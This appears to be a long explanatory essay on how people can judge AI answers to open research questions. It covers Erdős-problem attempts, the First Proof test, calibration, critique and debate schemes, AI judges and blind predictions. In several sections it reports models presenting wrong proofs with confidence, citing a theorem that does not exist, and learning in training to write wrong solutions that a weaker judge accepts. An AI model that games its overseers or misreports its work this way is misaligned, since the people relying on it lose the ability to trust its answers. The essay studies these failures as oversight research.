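Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on easy material, such as school science, often answered college-level questions almost as well as models trained on such questions. But Yeganeh Kordi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked questions by how thousands of models had done on them and found that what a model learned at one level of difficulty often carried over poorly to much easier or harder questions.

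All these experiments used hard questions with known answers so that the responses could be graded. Applying their results to questions nobody has answered is another extrapolation, though a shorter one. By 2026 researchers had begun to measure success on open problems more directly.

### "Solved" problems that were already solved

Many of these measurements use problems from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed over a thousand. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to SiliconANGLE (2026), because the model had found published solutions that he hadn't known about.

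The label "open" had misled people. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that it means roughly that at least one mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and not found one. GPT-5 had only shown that it could search well. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a broader collection, had the same weakness. A second review of its problems found one whose answer was already in the literature.

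Two months after Weil's post, Google DeepMind made a more careful attempt, running an agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom still listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the attempt, including all its failures. Aletheia is based on Gemini Deep Think, which had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a gold-medal score. The agent writes a solution, checks it with a language-model verifier, and revises it. People then marked the solutions that the verifier had passed.

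| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Solutions that the AI verifier passed | 212 |
| Solutions that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Wrong | 137 (68.5%) |
| Technically right | 63 (31.5%) |
| Right about the question Erdős meant | 13 (6.5%) |
| Apparently new, in whole or in part | 5 (2.5%) |

The verifier rejected solutions to about 70% of the problems, and nearly two thirds of those it passed were still wrong. A gold medallist's success rate had fallen sharply, as expected when few solutions are correct to begin with and the check is imperfect.

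Fifty of the solutions were technically right but didn't answer the question Erdős meant. Most of them exploited an unclear or faulty problem statement. In problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a fairly difficult problem that the website had copied accurately from a paper by Erdős, but outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misstated it. Formal proof can have the same problem, since Lean would have accepted a proof of the faulty version.

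The last step took the most work. Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new results, but searches and outside experts cut this to five. Eight of the 13 meaningful answers were already in the literature, and Aletheia had found three of those by itself, apparently without looking them up. One was nearly the same as a problem from a 2012 Chinese team selection test. A model may reproduce a solution it absorbed in training without any sign of where it came from, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". They also say that none of the five new results would make a research paper by itself, and that the right expert could easily have found any of them.

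*From Solvers to Research* (2026) sensibly warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include solutions that the system only looked up, and nobody knows how many of the 700 questions were really open. Also, no human graded the solutions that the verifier rejected, and some of those may have been right.

### First Proof

A cleaner test uses questions whose answers exist but have never been published. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) is such a test. Eleven mathematicians shared ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted until 13 February 2026. Before then, anyone could try the questions without access to the answers.

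The organisers themselves tested models such as GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, and two of the proofs were correct. OpenAI also tried the problems with an unreleased model and at one point believed at least six of its solutions were probably right, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of them. For some problems, OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* presented the best of a few attempts, as selected by people, so it's hard to say how much of that success was due to the model.

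For the second round in June, the organisers ran every system themselves and allowed no human help. Experts passed five of the ten proofs that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced from a single prompt. Scientific American reported that the best system, ProofCouncil, a program that calls several models many times, got six or seven. The uncertainty is about one problem on which a technical fault stopped it from submitting anything. In October, First Proof (2026) reported seven out of ten for GPT-6 Astra and nine for a new version of ProofCouncil. The price also fell, from $117 to $36 for the single model and from about $3,200 to $1,888 for ProofCouncil.

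Within eight months, success rose from two in ten to nine in ten. The rounds aren't strictly comparable, since the problems and the marking changed each time, but a change in difficulty would have to be very large to explain that rise.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems' solutions in June tended to treat routine steps in great detail and hurry over the hardest ones, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". On a geometry problem set by Larry Guth of MIT, ChatGPT quoted a theorem nearly identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper of Guth's, which contains no such theorem. On another problem, it cited a real result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere. The organisers note that a non-expert would have had trouble spotting this.

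A human simulator would make this kind of mistake, because the text looks like a proof to anyone who doesn't check the crucial step. But a stuck student may write the same thing, so we can't tell from these failures which process produced them. They do show that a solution can become more convincing without becoming more correct, and that it takes a specialist to notice.

The systems also did best on problems that resembled published results. Three of them solved a problem about paper bands by adapting an earlier proof by the mathematician who set the problem. This fits the track-record view quite well, since success carried over best to questions close to familiar ones. But a frontier question may be far from any familiar one, and it can be hard to tell how far until somebody solves it.

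First Proof has another limit as a guide to frontier questions. Mathematicians had already proved each June problem in at most eight pages and each October problem in at most twelve. The problems were therefore solvable with known ideas and a reasonable amount of work, but nobody knows whether that is true of a question that has been open for 50 years.

### Sixty-eight problems that nobody had solved

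*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI systems on real open problems. Bloom, who had criticised people for treating his website as a benchmark, chose the 68 conjectures he thought most interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each system had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. Comparator, the program later used to check the Riemann proof, checked the submissions, so wrong answers had almost no chance of being accepted.

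A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's score was far below the seven out of ten it achieved in First Proof a few weeks later. The gap is partly because everything had to be written in Lean, and a system may find a correct argument but run out of money before formalising it. Most of the gap is probably due to the problems themselves, which many people had already tried and failed to solve.

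A lead of two problems over the other models could easily be luck if each model gets only one attempt. But Adamczewski and Bloom ran Astra again, and it solved one of its two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. With larger budgets and other settings, it solved three more conjectures at least once. They tried 56 of the remaining 63 between two and five times each, 172 attempts in all, without success. The whole effort cost over $220,000. More attempts evidently help much more with problems near the edge of what the system can do than with others.

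One of the extra three was probably the oldest open Erdős problem, from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same total. The powers of two have this property, since 1, 2, 4 and 8 give every total from 0 to 15 exactly once. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 has it too, and its largest number is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that in a set of n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets whose largest number was about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the percentage can be as small as we like, so the conjecture is false.

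Erdős expected the opposite answer. He and two colleagues had also expected the opposite on one of the two problems that Astra solved within the budget. Astra can therefore do more than repeat what experts already believe, which would have been wrong both times. However, it needed a proof that Lean would accept, and Lean would have rejected a popular wrong answer. The result is weak evidence of what Astra would report about a disease, where people might readily accept a popular wrong answer.

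Success rates depend at least as much on the choice of problems as on the choice of system. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and gave them to three OpenAI models in turn, ending with GPT-6 Astra Pro. The models produced candidate solutions for more than 60% of the conjectures (70 counterexamples and 55 proofs), compared with Astra's 3% on Bloom's list. Most conjectures in recent papers have been worked on only by their authors, whereas Bloom picked problems that had attracted a great deal of effort.

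The 60% figure is also much less reliable, because no expert checked the solutions. Another copy of the same model reviewed them and passed 84%. Some of the counterexamples used cases that the authors had surely meant to exclude, such as a graph with a single point. Jenne and colleagues had a model sort the counterexamples from the first two rounds that had passed review, and it classed about 60% as standard examples that a specialist would know to try.

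AI has also improved very quickly at open problems. In December 2025 Aletheia's new results were at the level of exercises or slightly above. By September 2026 AI had solved three famous Erdős problems, including one about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, and Bloom was calling the solutions a "watershed moment". Judging a September system by the December figures would have been far too pessimistic. A success rate on frontier questions is worth quoting only with the model, the date and the method of choosing the problems, and even then it may be out of date within months.

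### Confidence and abstention

Even a system that is right 3% of the time would be useful if it could identify its correct answers. That depends on calibration. A well-calibrated system is right nine times in ten when it gives answers with 90% confidence.

Standard marking schemes discourage models from admitting that they don't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) starts its argument from benchmarks that give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers who select models by such scores will end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

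A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and no answer earns 0. A system that is right with probability p can expect p − k(1 − p) points if it answers, which is more than zero only if

p > k / (1 + k).

If wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of k = 1, the system should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, and with k = 9, only if it is more than 90% sure. Whoever writes the marking scheme can therefore choose how sure a system should be before it answers, if the system can judge how likely it is to be right.

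First Proof introduced negative marks in October so that giving no answer would score better than giving a wrong one. Systems tested earlier mostly had no such incentive to withhold an answer. In June, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT not to return until it had a complete proof, which may partly explain its false claims of success. Some other systems described their failed attempts as partial.

It is much less clear that confidence stays accurate as questions get harder. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The predictions were good on familiar kinds of question but poorly calibrated on new ones. On *Humanity's Last Exam* in early 2025, the leading models got few questions right and gave most of their wrong answers with high confidence. That test exaggerates the problem, since its organisers kept only questions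 that leading models got wrong, and some of the answer keys were faulty. But neither flaw applies to Aletheia's verifier, which passed 137 wrong solutions.

Good calibration overall can also hide bad calibration on hard questions. Suppose a system states 90% confidence in each of its answers to 1,000 questions. It gets 873 of 900 easy questions right and 27 of 100 hard ones. It is right 900 times in total, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But it is right on only 27% of the hard questions, and a frontier question is far more likely to resemble those. Developers can check for this problem by reporting calibration separately at each level of difficulty, up to the hardest questions with reliable answers.

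Beyond that level the latent-knowledge problem returns in another form, because a system could learn to state the confidence that people would find reasonable. In mathematics, a developer could partly get round this by having the system estimate how likely its answer to each open problem is to be right before it tries to write a Lean proof, then comparing those estimates with which proofs Lean accepts. The comparison would be one-sided, because failure to produce a proof wouldn't show that the answer was wrong, but it would measure confidence on questions that nobody could have marked in advance.

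## Can AI help people judge answers they could not judge alone?

A system's confidence and past scores are of little help in judging an answer that is far from anything people have tested the system on. People may still be able to judge such an answer with the right help. Scalable oversight aims to provide this help, and most of its methods depend on the premise that checking an answer is easier than finding it.

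### Is checking easier than finding?

For some questions, checking an answer is easier than finding it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The gap widens as the numbers grow. No publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor a well-chosen 600-digit number in a human lifetime, yet a laptop can multiply the two factors almost instantly.

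A long argument with one hidden flaw is hard to check. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. A specialist who checks 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of looking at the false one, and might not notice the mistake even then. The mistake in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem went unnoticed for 11 years, although plenty of mathematicians could read the proof. To confirm that an argument is right, somebody has to check every step, which can take as long as finding the argument did.

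For most frontier questions, nobody knows how hard it will be to check an answer. One quick experiment might be enough to test a proposed cause of a disease, or the test might take decades. Nie and colleagues tried to measure the gap between answering and checking for language models, using 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of them correctly, but when it marked other models' answers, it was right 65% of the time. The 65% is less impressive than it looks, because a guess is much more likely to produce a correct verdict than a correct answer. There are only two possible verdicts, so flipping a coin would get half of them right. When most of the answers are wrong, rejecting all of them would do better than the coin.

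### Asking for a critique

The simplest kind of help is a critique, in which a model looks for flaws in a proposed answer and reports them to the person judging it. For example, a reviewer may never think to test a sorting program on an empty list, but once the model suggests it, the reviewer can run the test in seconds and see the program crash.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that, in earlier research, critiques written by AI models helped people spot flaws in summaries and code. But the critics also reported flaws that weren't there. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was also harder to criticise.

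Elasky and colleagues tested AI critics on programming problems and visual logic puzzles with checkable answers. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. The same model, as critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model decided whether it was right. For comparison, the weaker model also judged solutions after reading only the proposer's argument, an arrangement that researchers call consultancy.

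The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. In those three, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Further rounds of rebuttal after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

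Five pairs are too few to establish why critics sometimes fail, especially because the three successful pairs were also the most capable. In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same researchers added a mathematics test and described the condition as a minimum level of judge ability.

On a frontier question, it should be easy to find a critic that knows more than the judge, but it is harder to ensure that the judge can check the critic's claims. A mathematician who hears that a lemma fails for even numbers can try it with 2. But if the critic objects that two kinds of convergence don't coincide in some unfamiliar space, checking may take her a week, and she may be tempted to take the critic's word for it.

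### Two debaters and a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems debate, with a reward for whichever one convinces a human judge. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than refuting one.

A debate can settle a claim that the judge has no time to check. Suppose, for example, that one system, Alice, claims that 1,024 numbers add up to 50,000, and the judge can look up only one of the numbers. The other system, Bob, says the total is wrong. Alice must then give a subtotal for each half of the list. If her subtotals don't add up to 50,000, the judge can see that immediately. If they do add up but the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong subtotal, Alice splits it again, and after ten rounds they have reached a single number, which the judge looks up.

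If Alice's total is wrong, Bob can always win by tracing the error down to a number she misstated, but he can never win if her total is right and she answers honestly. The judge only has to do ten small additions and look at the list once. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle a very large class of problems this way. These include problems with no known short proof that a judge could read alone, such as who wins certain board games with perfect play.

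But Bob can pick the right half only because he can add up the numbers himself.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Suppose Alice instead breaks a false claim into hundreds of steps so that neither she nor Bob can tell which step is wrong. Bob may have good reason to think the conclusion is false, but he can't point to the flaw. Any one step the judge examines will almost certainly be correct. In an honest argument every step is correct, so the two arguments look nearly the same to the judge. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated-arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020) and reported that dishonest debaters could often exploit it in ordinary debates between people. The judge also can't solve the problem by rejecting every argument in which Bob finds no flaw, because that would rule out all the correct ones.

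Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a way round this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, now the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each smaller claim is to be true. Alice then chooses one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim.

So Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If he suspects that one of 1,000 steps is false, he can say that each has a 99.9% chance of being true, assuming the steps before it are. The chance that the whole argument holds is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she has no good way to show that any particular estimate is too low.

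A correct argument can also lose. If all 1,000 steps are true, Bob's estimates are each too low by only a tenth of a percentage point, which a judge would hardly notice. If he had said 99.99% each time, the whole argument would have had a 90% chance of holding. The method therefore needs stability, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, stability matters for usefulness but not for safety, because an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument without it.

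A check on frontier answers should err toward rejecting right answers rather than accepting wrong ones. But long chains of reasoning in which the conclusion depends on every step seem most likely to be unstable. Mathematicians can check such chains in Lean, but economists can't use it to check an equally long argument about the effects of a new tax.

### Debates in front of real judges

In most early trials of debate, the judge had to answer questions about a long story without seeing it, while the debaters could quote from it. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 84% of the time after hearing skilled human debaters, compared with 74% after hearing a single consultant. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and reported that human judges were right 88% of the time, up from 60% without help.

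In those trials the debaters gave the judge facts as well as arguments. In 2024, a Google DeepMind team let the judge see everything the debaters could see, and judges who heard a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered the question alone. This is closer to the situation with open questions, where a judge may have all the evidence and still be unable to tell what it shows.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, without giving either copy a secret text. Each judge chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

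The share of judges who answered correctly rose from 41% to 58% after one debate. Hearing a single consultant made no real difference (51% before and 49% after). The gain from debate is encouraging, but the group that read debates started well below chance and finished only a little above it. With roughly 100 people in each group, the final nine-point gap between the groups could be partly luck. Pooling several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65%. Letting the judges discuss the question first didn't help.

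When weaker AI models judged the debates, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance. A developer who replaces human judges with AI to save money therefore can't assume that debate will help the AI judges too.

The way debaters argue can also change the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's speeches to include padding, jargon, logical fallacies, or an early point meant to dominate the reader's thinking. The evidence in the story stayed the same, but verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the rewritten speeches, whether or not it was right. That shift is about half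 the size of the improvement that debate produced in Carro and colleagues' trial.

Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six language models, so a rhetorical trick chosen at random might sway judges less. But a system that practises against a judge for thousands of rounds could probably find tricks that work better than theirs.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tried such practice on mathematics problems. In the simpler of their two set-ups, a model from Google's Gemini family wrote solutions, a weaker model judged whether the final answer was right, and training rewarded the solutions that the judge accepted. The judge soon became less reliable because the stronger model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. Rewards kept rising while the share of right answers fell.

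In the other set-up, the strong model also took turns as a critic and earned a reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the real answer key. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak. A method that gets worse after its peak is hard to use safely, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

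However, Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, whether or not the solution was right. They think this will probably happen unless developers restrict the debaters. A real flaw in a frontier proof may well take more than 150 words to explain.

### Answers that contradict each other

People can find some of an AI system's mistakes without an answer key or a critic by checking whether its answers to related questions contradict each other. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that a conjecture is true and, in a new conversation, a 50% probability that it is false. The two figures add up to 120% when they should add up to 100%. Someone who used them as prices would pay 70 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the conjecture is true and 50 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false,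 spending $1.20 to get back exactly $1.

At least one of the figures must therefore be wrong, but their sum doesn't show which. A 50% chance that the conjecture is false implies a 50% chance that it is true, not 70%, so the model's confidence in it varies by as much as 20 points depending on how somebody asks. A careful reader would give little weight to either number.

The same idea works for other kinds of question. In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr found that a strong chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. They also found that GPT-4 predicted that sports records would improve and then get worse, which records can't do. A person can notice these contradictions without being good at chess or forecasting.

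Nie and colleagues used a different consistency check. A model reads an answer, infers what question that answer addresses, and compares it with the original question. This may catch a well-argued answer to the wrong question.

But passing such a check is only weak evidence that an answer is right. A model that always gives a false conjecture a 90% chance of being true and a 10% chance of being false is consistent, and so is a good textbook account of a mistaken theory. If developers start rewarding consistency, a model could also learn to produce its second figure by subtracting the first from 100, which would make the two add up without making either more accurate.

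### Five hundred unsolved questions

UQ, the collection of unsolved questions that Nie and colleagues published in August 2025, combines several of these methods, and people then checked some of the results. To find hard questions among the unanswered ones on Stack Exchange, Nie and colleagues had one model attempt each question and another estimate how likely the attempt was to be right. They dropped a question if that estimate was above 40%, or if the second model estimated that human experts had more than a 70% chance of solving it.

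The main validator first runs the consistency check just described, then looks for errors of fact or logic, and finally checks whether the answer is correct and complete. The model produces three verdicts at each stage, and the answer fails if any of them is a rejection.

Nie and colleagues tested this by running validators on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, without giving the validators the answer key. About 13% of the answers were right.

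| Check | Verdicts that were correct | Accepted answers that were right | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a simple question | 22% | 13% | 91% |
| o3, with a simple question | 58% | 21% | 78% |
| o3, in three stages | 82% | 31% | 34% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three stages, both accepting | 85% | 40% | 25% |

A marker who rejected all 500 answers would have been correct 87% of the time, which beats every validator in the table. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to compare validators, and the share of accepted answers that were right is more useful. When Claude checked answers with a simple question, that share was 13%, the same as before the check. The strictest validator raised it to 40%, but also rejected three quarters of the right answers. More checking didn't always help. When o3 made five passes at each stage, it accepted fewer right answers,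 and a smaller share of the answers it accepted were right.

For 144 of the 500 unsolved questions, at least one model's answer passed the three-stage validator. People checked 91 of these questions and confirmed a correct answer to 10. Six of those 10 were in mathematics, and the others included one about old computers. It is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right, so wrong answers tended to be checked first, and the true share may be somewhat higher than 10 in 91. One common failure was citing papers that don't exist, which the validator couldn't catch because it had no way to look them up.

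By June 2026, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* page listed nine models, all from 2025, and still only 10 solved questions. GPT-5 had passed the validator on 88 questions, more than any other model, but nobody had confirmed any of its answers, perhaps because nobody had checked them. On UQ's *DeepSeek R1* page, an answer from August 2025 still carried the label "Needs Human Verification". The validators save people a great deal of reading, but they leave more than a hundred hard answers that only people can confirm, and few specialists have volunteered to do so.

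### What an AI judge loses without the key

Much of the evidence that AI models make good judges comes from tests that gave them the reference answer. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested how well a model judges without it. They used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, a newer alternative to silicon cells. A typical question asks for the median efficiency of a certain type of cell across all published studies. They computed the correct answers from a database of more than 45,000 devices, had six AI systems write 4,530 answers, and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to mark them.

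With the reference answer, Claude's verdicts were correct 99.4% of the time. Without it, they were correct 84.9% of the time, which still sounds good. But only 20.4% of the answers were right, so a judge could agree with the truth quite often just by rejecting most of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

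A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Without the key, Claude accepted 23.0% of the answers. If it had picked that many at random, it would have accepted a right answer in 4.7% of cases (0.204 × 0.230) and rejected a wrong one in 61.3% (0.796 × 0.770), for a chance agreement of 66.0%. The actual agreement was 84.9%, so kappa is (0.849 − 0.660) / (1 − 0.660), or about 0.56. The published figure is 0.557, compared with 0.982 when Claude had the key.

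Without the key, about 62% of the answers that Claude accepted were right, compared with more than 99% when it had the key. Giving it up to eight passages from the scientific literature hardly helped (kappa was 0.576), because nobody can check a median over hundreds of papers by reading parts of a few. On questions about trends and comparisons, Claude without the key did hardly better than chance.

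The most worrying result is that Claude was worst at catching wrong answers from the best of the six systems, which people would have most reason to use. This system could query the database and got 52.6% of its answers right. Claude accepted 46.6% of its wrong answers, but only 6% to 11% of the wrong answers from systems that searched through text. When Claude could also see the queries, it caught some of the mistakes it had missed, such as a mean in place of a median, and accepted 26% of the wrong answers.

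Han and colleagues conclude that trustworthy marking in the physical sciences needs reference answers computed from data. That is impossible for a frontier question, but their experiment doesn't rule out other kinds of AI checking. Their AI judge had to rely mostly on reading an answer and judging how plausible it sounded. A judge that could run its own queries on the same database might have done much better. Claude Code, for example, was useful for checking the Riemann proof because it ran other programs.

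### Judges that make the same mistakes

Asking several AI judges instead of one improves accuracy only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models mark answers as right or wrong. The best single judge was correct 89.55% of the time. The best jury of three, deciding by majority vote, reached only 89.61%, because the best models shared most of their mistakes. Three equally accurate judges whose errors were independent would have reached about 97%.

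Shared mistakes may become a bigger problem as models improve. In 2025 Shashwat Goel and colleagues compared many language models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They also found that a model used as a judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. Nie and colleagues found the same bias with simple prompts. Gemini especially overrated its own answers, and OpenAI's models overrated one another's, while Claude overrated every model's answers. The three-stage validator built on o3 removed most of this bias.

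Using different models can help more than using more copies of one model. Carro and colleagues put seven AI judges on a panel and told some to hold a true belief and others a false one. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. When the panel mixed different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion made the panel more accurate. But the mixed panel still finished at only 64% accuracy, and on a frontier question nobody can measure how many mistakes the models share, because that requires knowing the answers.

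### Experts who settle disputes

AI help may work better if people have something to start from. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports on the specialists' own fields. Among these claims, the researchers hid some that they already knew to be correct or faulty. Most of the hidden claims were real sentences with a mistake added. The specialists had published in these fields and knew that their full pay depended on hidden tests, but they judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. About four in five of those claims were faulty, so someone who rejected every claim would have done better.

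Huang and colleagues then had the specialists judge disagreements between the recorded verdicts and an AI agent that checked the same claims against the literature. Where the agent disagreed with a verdict, it had to give its evidence, and the specialist decided which side had the better case. If the agent won, the record changed. After three rounds, each with a stronger agent, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9%. *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an account by Amazon, the company behind much of the project, attributes the improvement to the fact that auditors can compare two concrete cases and don't have to find all the evidence themselves.

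The specialists were selective about following the agent. They changed their minds four times out of five when they had been wrong and the agent was right, but the agent misled them about one time in six when they had been right and it was wrong. This pattern helps if the agent is usually right, but it would do harm if the agent were usually wrong, as AI systems still are on the hardest open problems.

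It is hard to tell how much of the final accuracy came from the specialists. The strongest agent scored 87% by itself on the finished set of claims, though it had helped to revise the verdicts used to mark it, so the specialists may have added only a little. The audits took only about a third of the total expert time, because people rechecked only disputed claims and there were fewer of these each round.

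That saving also means that nobody reviews a claim when the specialist and the agent make the same mistake about it. Both were wrong on 11% of the hidden claims, and the specialists corrected none of these. Huang and colleagues also point out that their agents can only compare claims with what scientists have already published. The agents can check whether an AI system has accurately described the studies behind a new theory, but if nothing published addresses the theory itself, somebody has to run an experiment.

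## Can experiments and predictions replace the missing answer key?

An experiment can test an answer even when nobody knows the right one. In 1818 the French engineer Augustin Fresnel entered a prize competition with a theory that light is a wave. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that if Fresnel was right, a bright spot should appear in the centre of the shadow of a small round disc. Poisson thought this was absurd. François Arago, another judge, did the experiment and saw the spot.

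The spot was strong evidence because people who thought light consisted of particles had no reason to expect it. But it tested only one consequence of what Fresnel believed. He also thought that light was a vibration in an invisible substance called the ether, an idea physicists later abandoned. The spot appears whether or not there is an ether, so seeing it could not reveal that mistake. An AI system's explanation of a disease will also combine several claims, and a successful experiment supports only the ones needed to predict its result.

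Researchers can also test a system's predictions without running a new experiment for each one. The main options differ in how long they take and in how the answer might reach the system by some other route:

| Test | What it measures | Usual wait | How the answer can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| New experiment | Whether a predicted consequence occurs | Days to decades | The system may have met the result in obscure or unpublished work |
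| Blind prediction | Whether the system can find an answer that somebody is withholding | Months | Earlier papers or talks may contain most of the answer |
| Forecast | Whether the system's probabilities fit later events | Until the event | Hardly at all, if nobody knows the outcome yet |
| Retrospective test | Whether older information was enough to anticipate a later finding | Hours | The system may have seen newer text |

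### Answers that somebody is withholding

Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested how well entrants can predict the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The organisers choose proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out, or soon will, but have not published. Entrants get each protein's sequence of amino acids, the units that make it up, and predict where each one sits. The main score is the average of the percentages of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). A prediction with 40%, 70%, 90% and 100% of its amino acids within those distances scores 75. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and the organisers then regarded about 90 as comparable to an experiment.

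The structure of one protein that year was close to a real frontier question. Andrei Lupas's group in Germany had collected X-ray data on the protein for about a decade without managing to work out its structure. When they started from AlphaFold's prediction, they had the structure in half an hour, and their X-ray data were enough to confirm it.

The contest had shown that AlphaFold's predictions were usually right. In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with experimental data and found substantial errors in about a tenth of the parts it had given its highest confidence ratings. Biologists who need one particular structure therefore still have reason to measure it.

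Google tested its AI co-scientist, a set of cooperating agents that propose and rank hypotheses, on a single question whose answer was still unpublished. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, point out that an AI-generated hypothesis can take decades to validate, so they chose a question that years of laboratory work had already resolved. It was about pieces of DNA that turn up in many species of bacteria. These pieces build their own virus-like shells but not the tails they need to get into a cell. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had found that the pieces take tails from different viruses, which lets them enter different species. The co-scientist ranked this explanation first after two days.

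The test was less blind than it first appeared. New Scientist reported a few weeks after the announcement that a 2023 paper by the same group had already described the DNA pieces taking tails, and that the co-scientist had access to this paper. Penadés said that all the parts of the answer had been published and the system had put them together. That is still useful, since many discoveries consist of combining published facts. But the system had much less to work out than the laboratory had, and one question can't show how often it would succeed.

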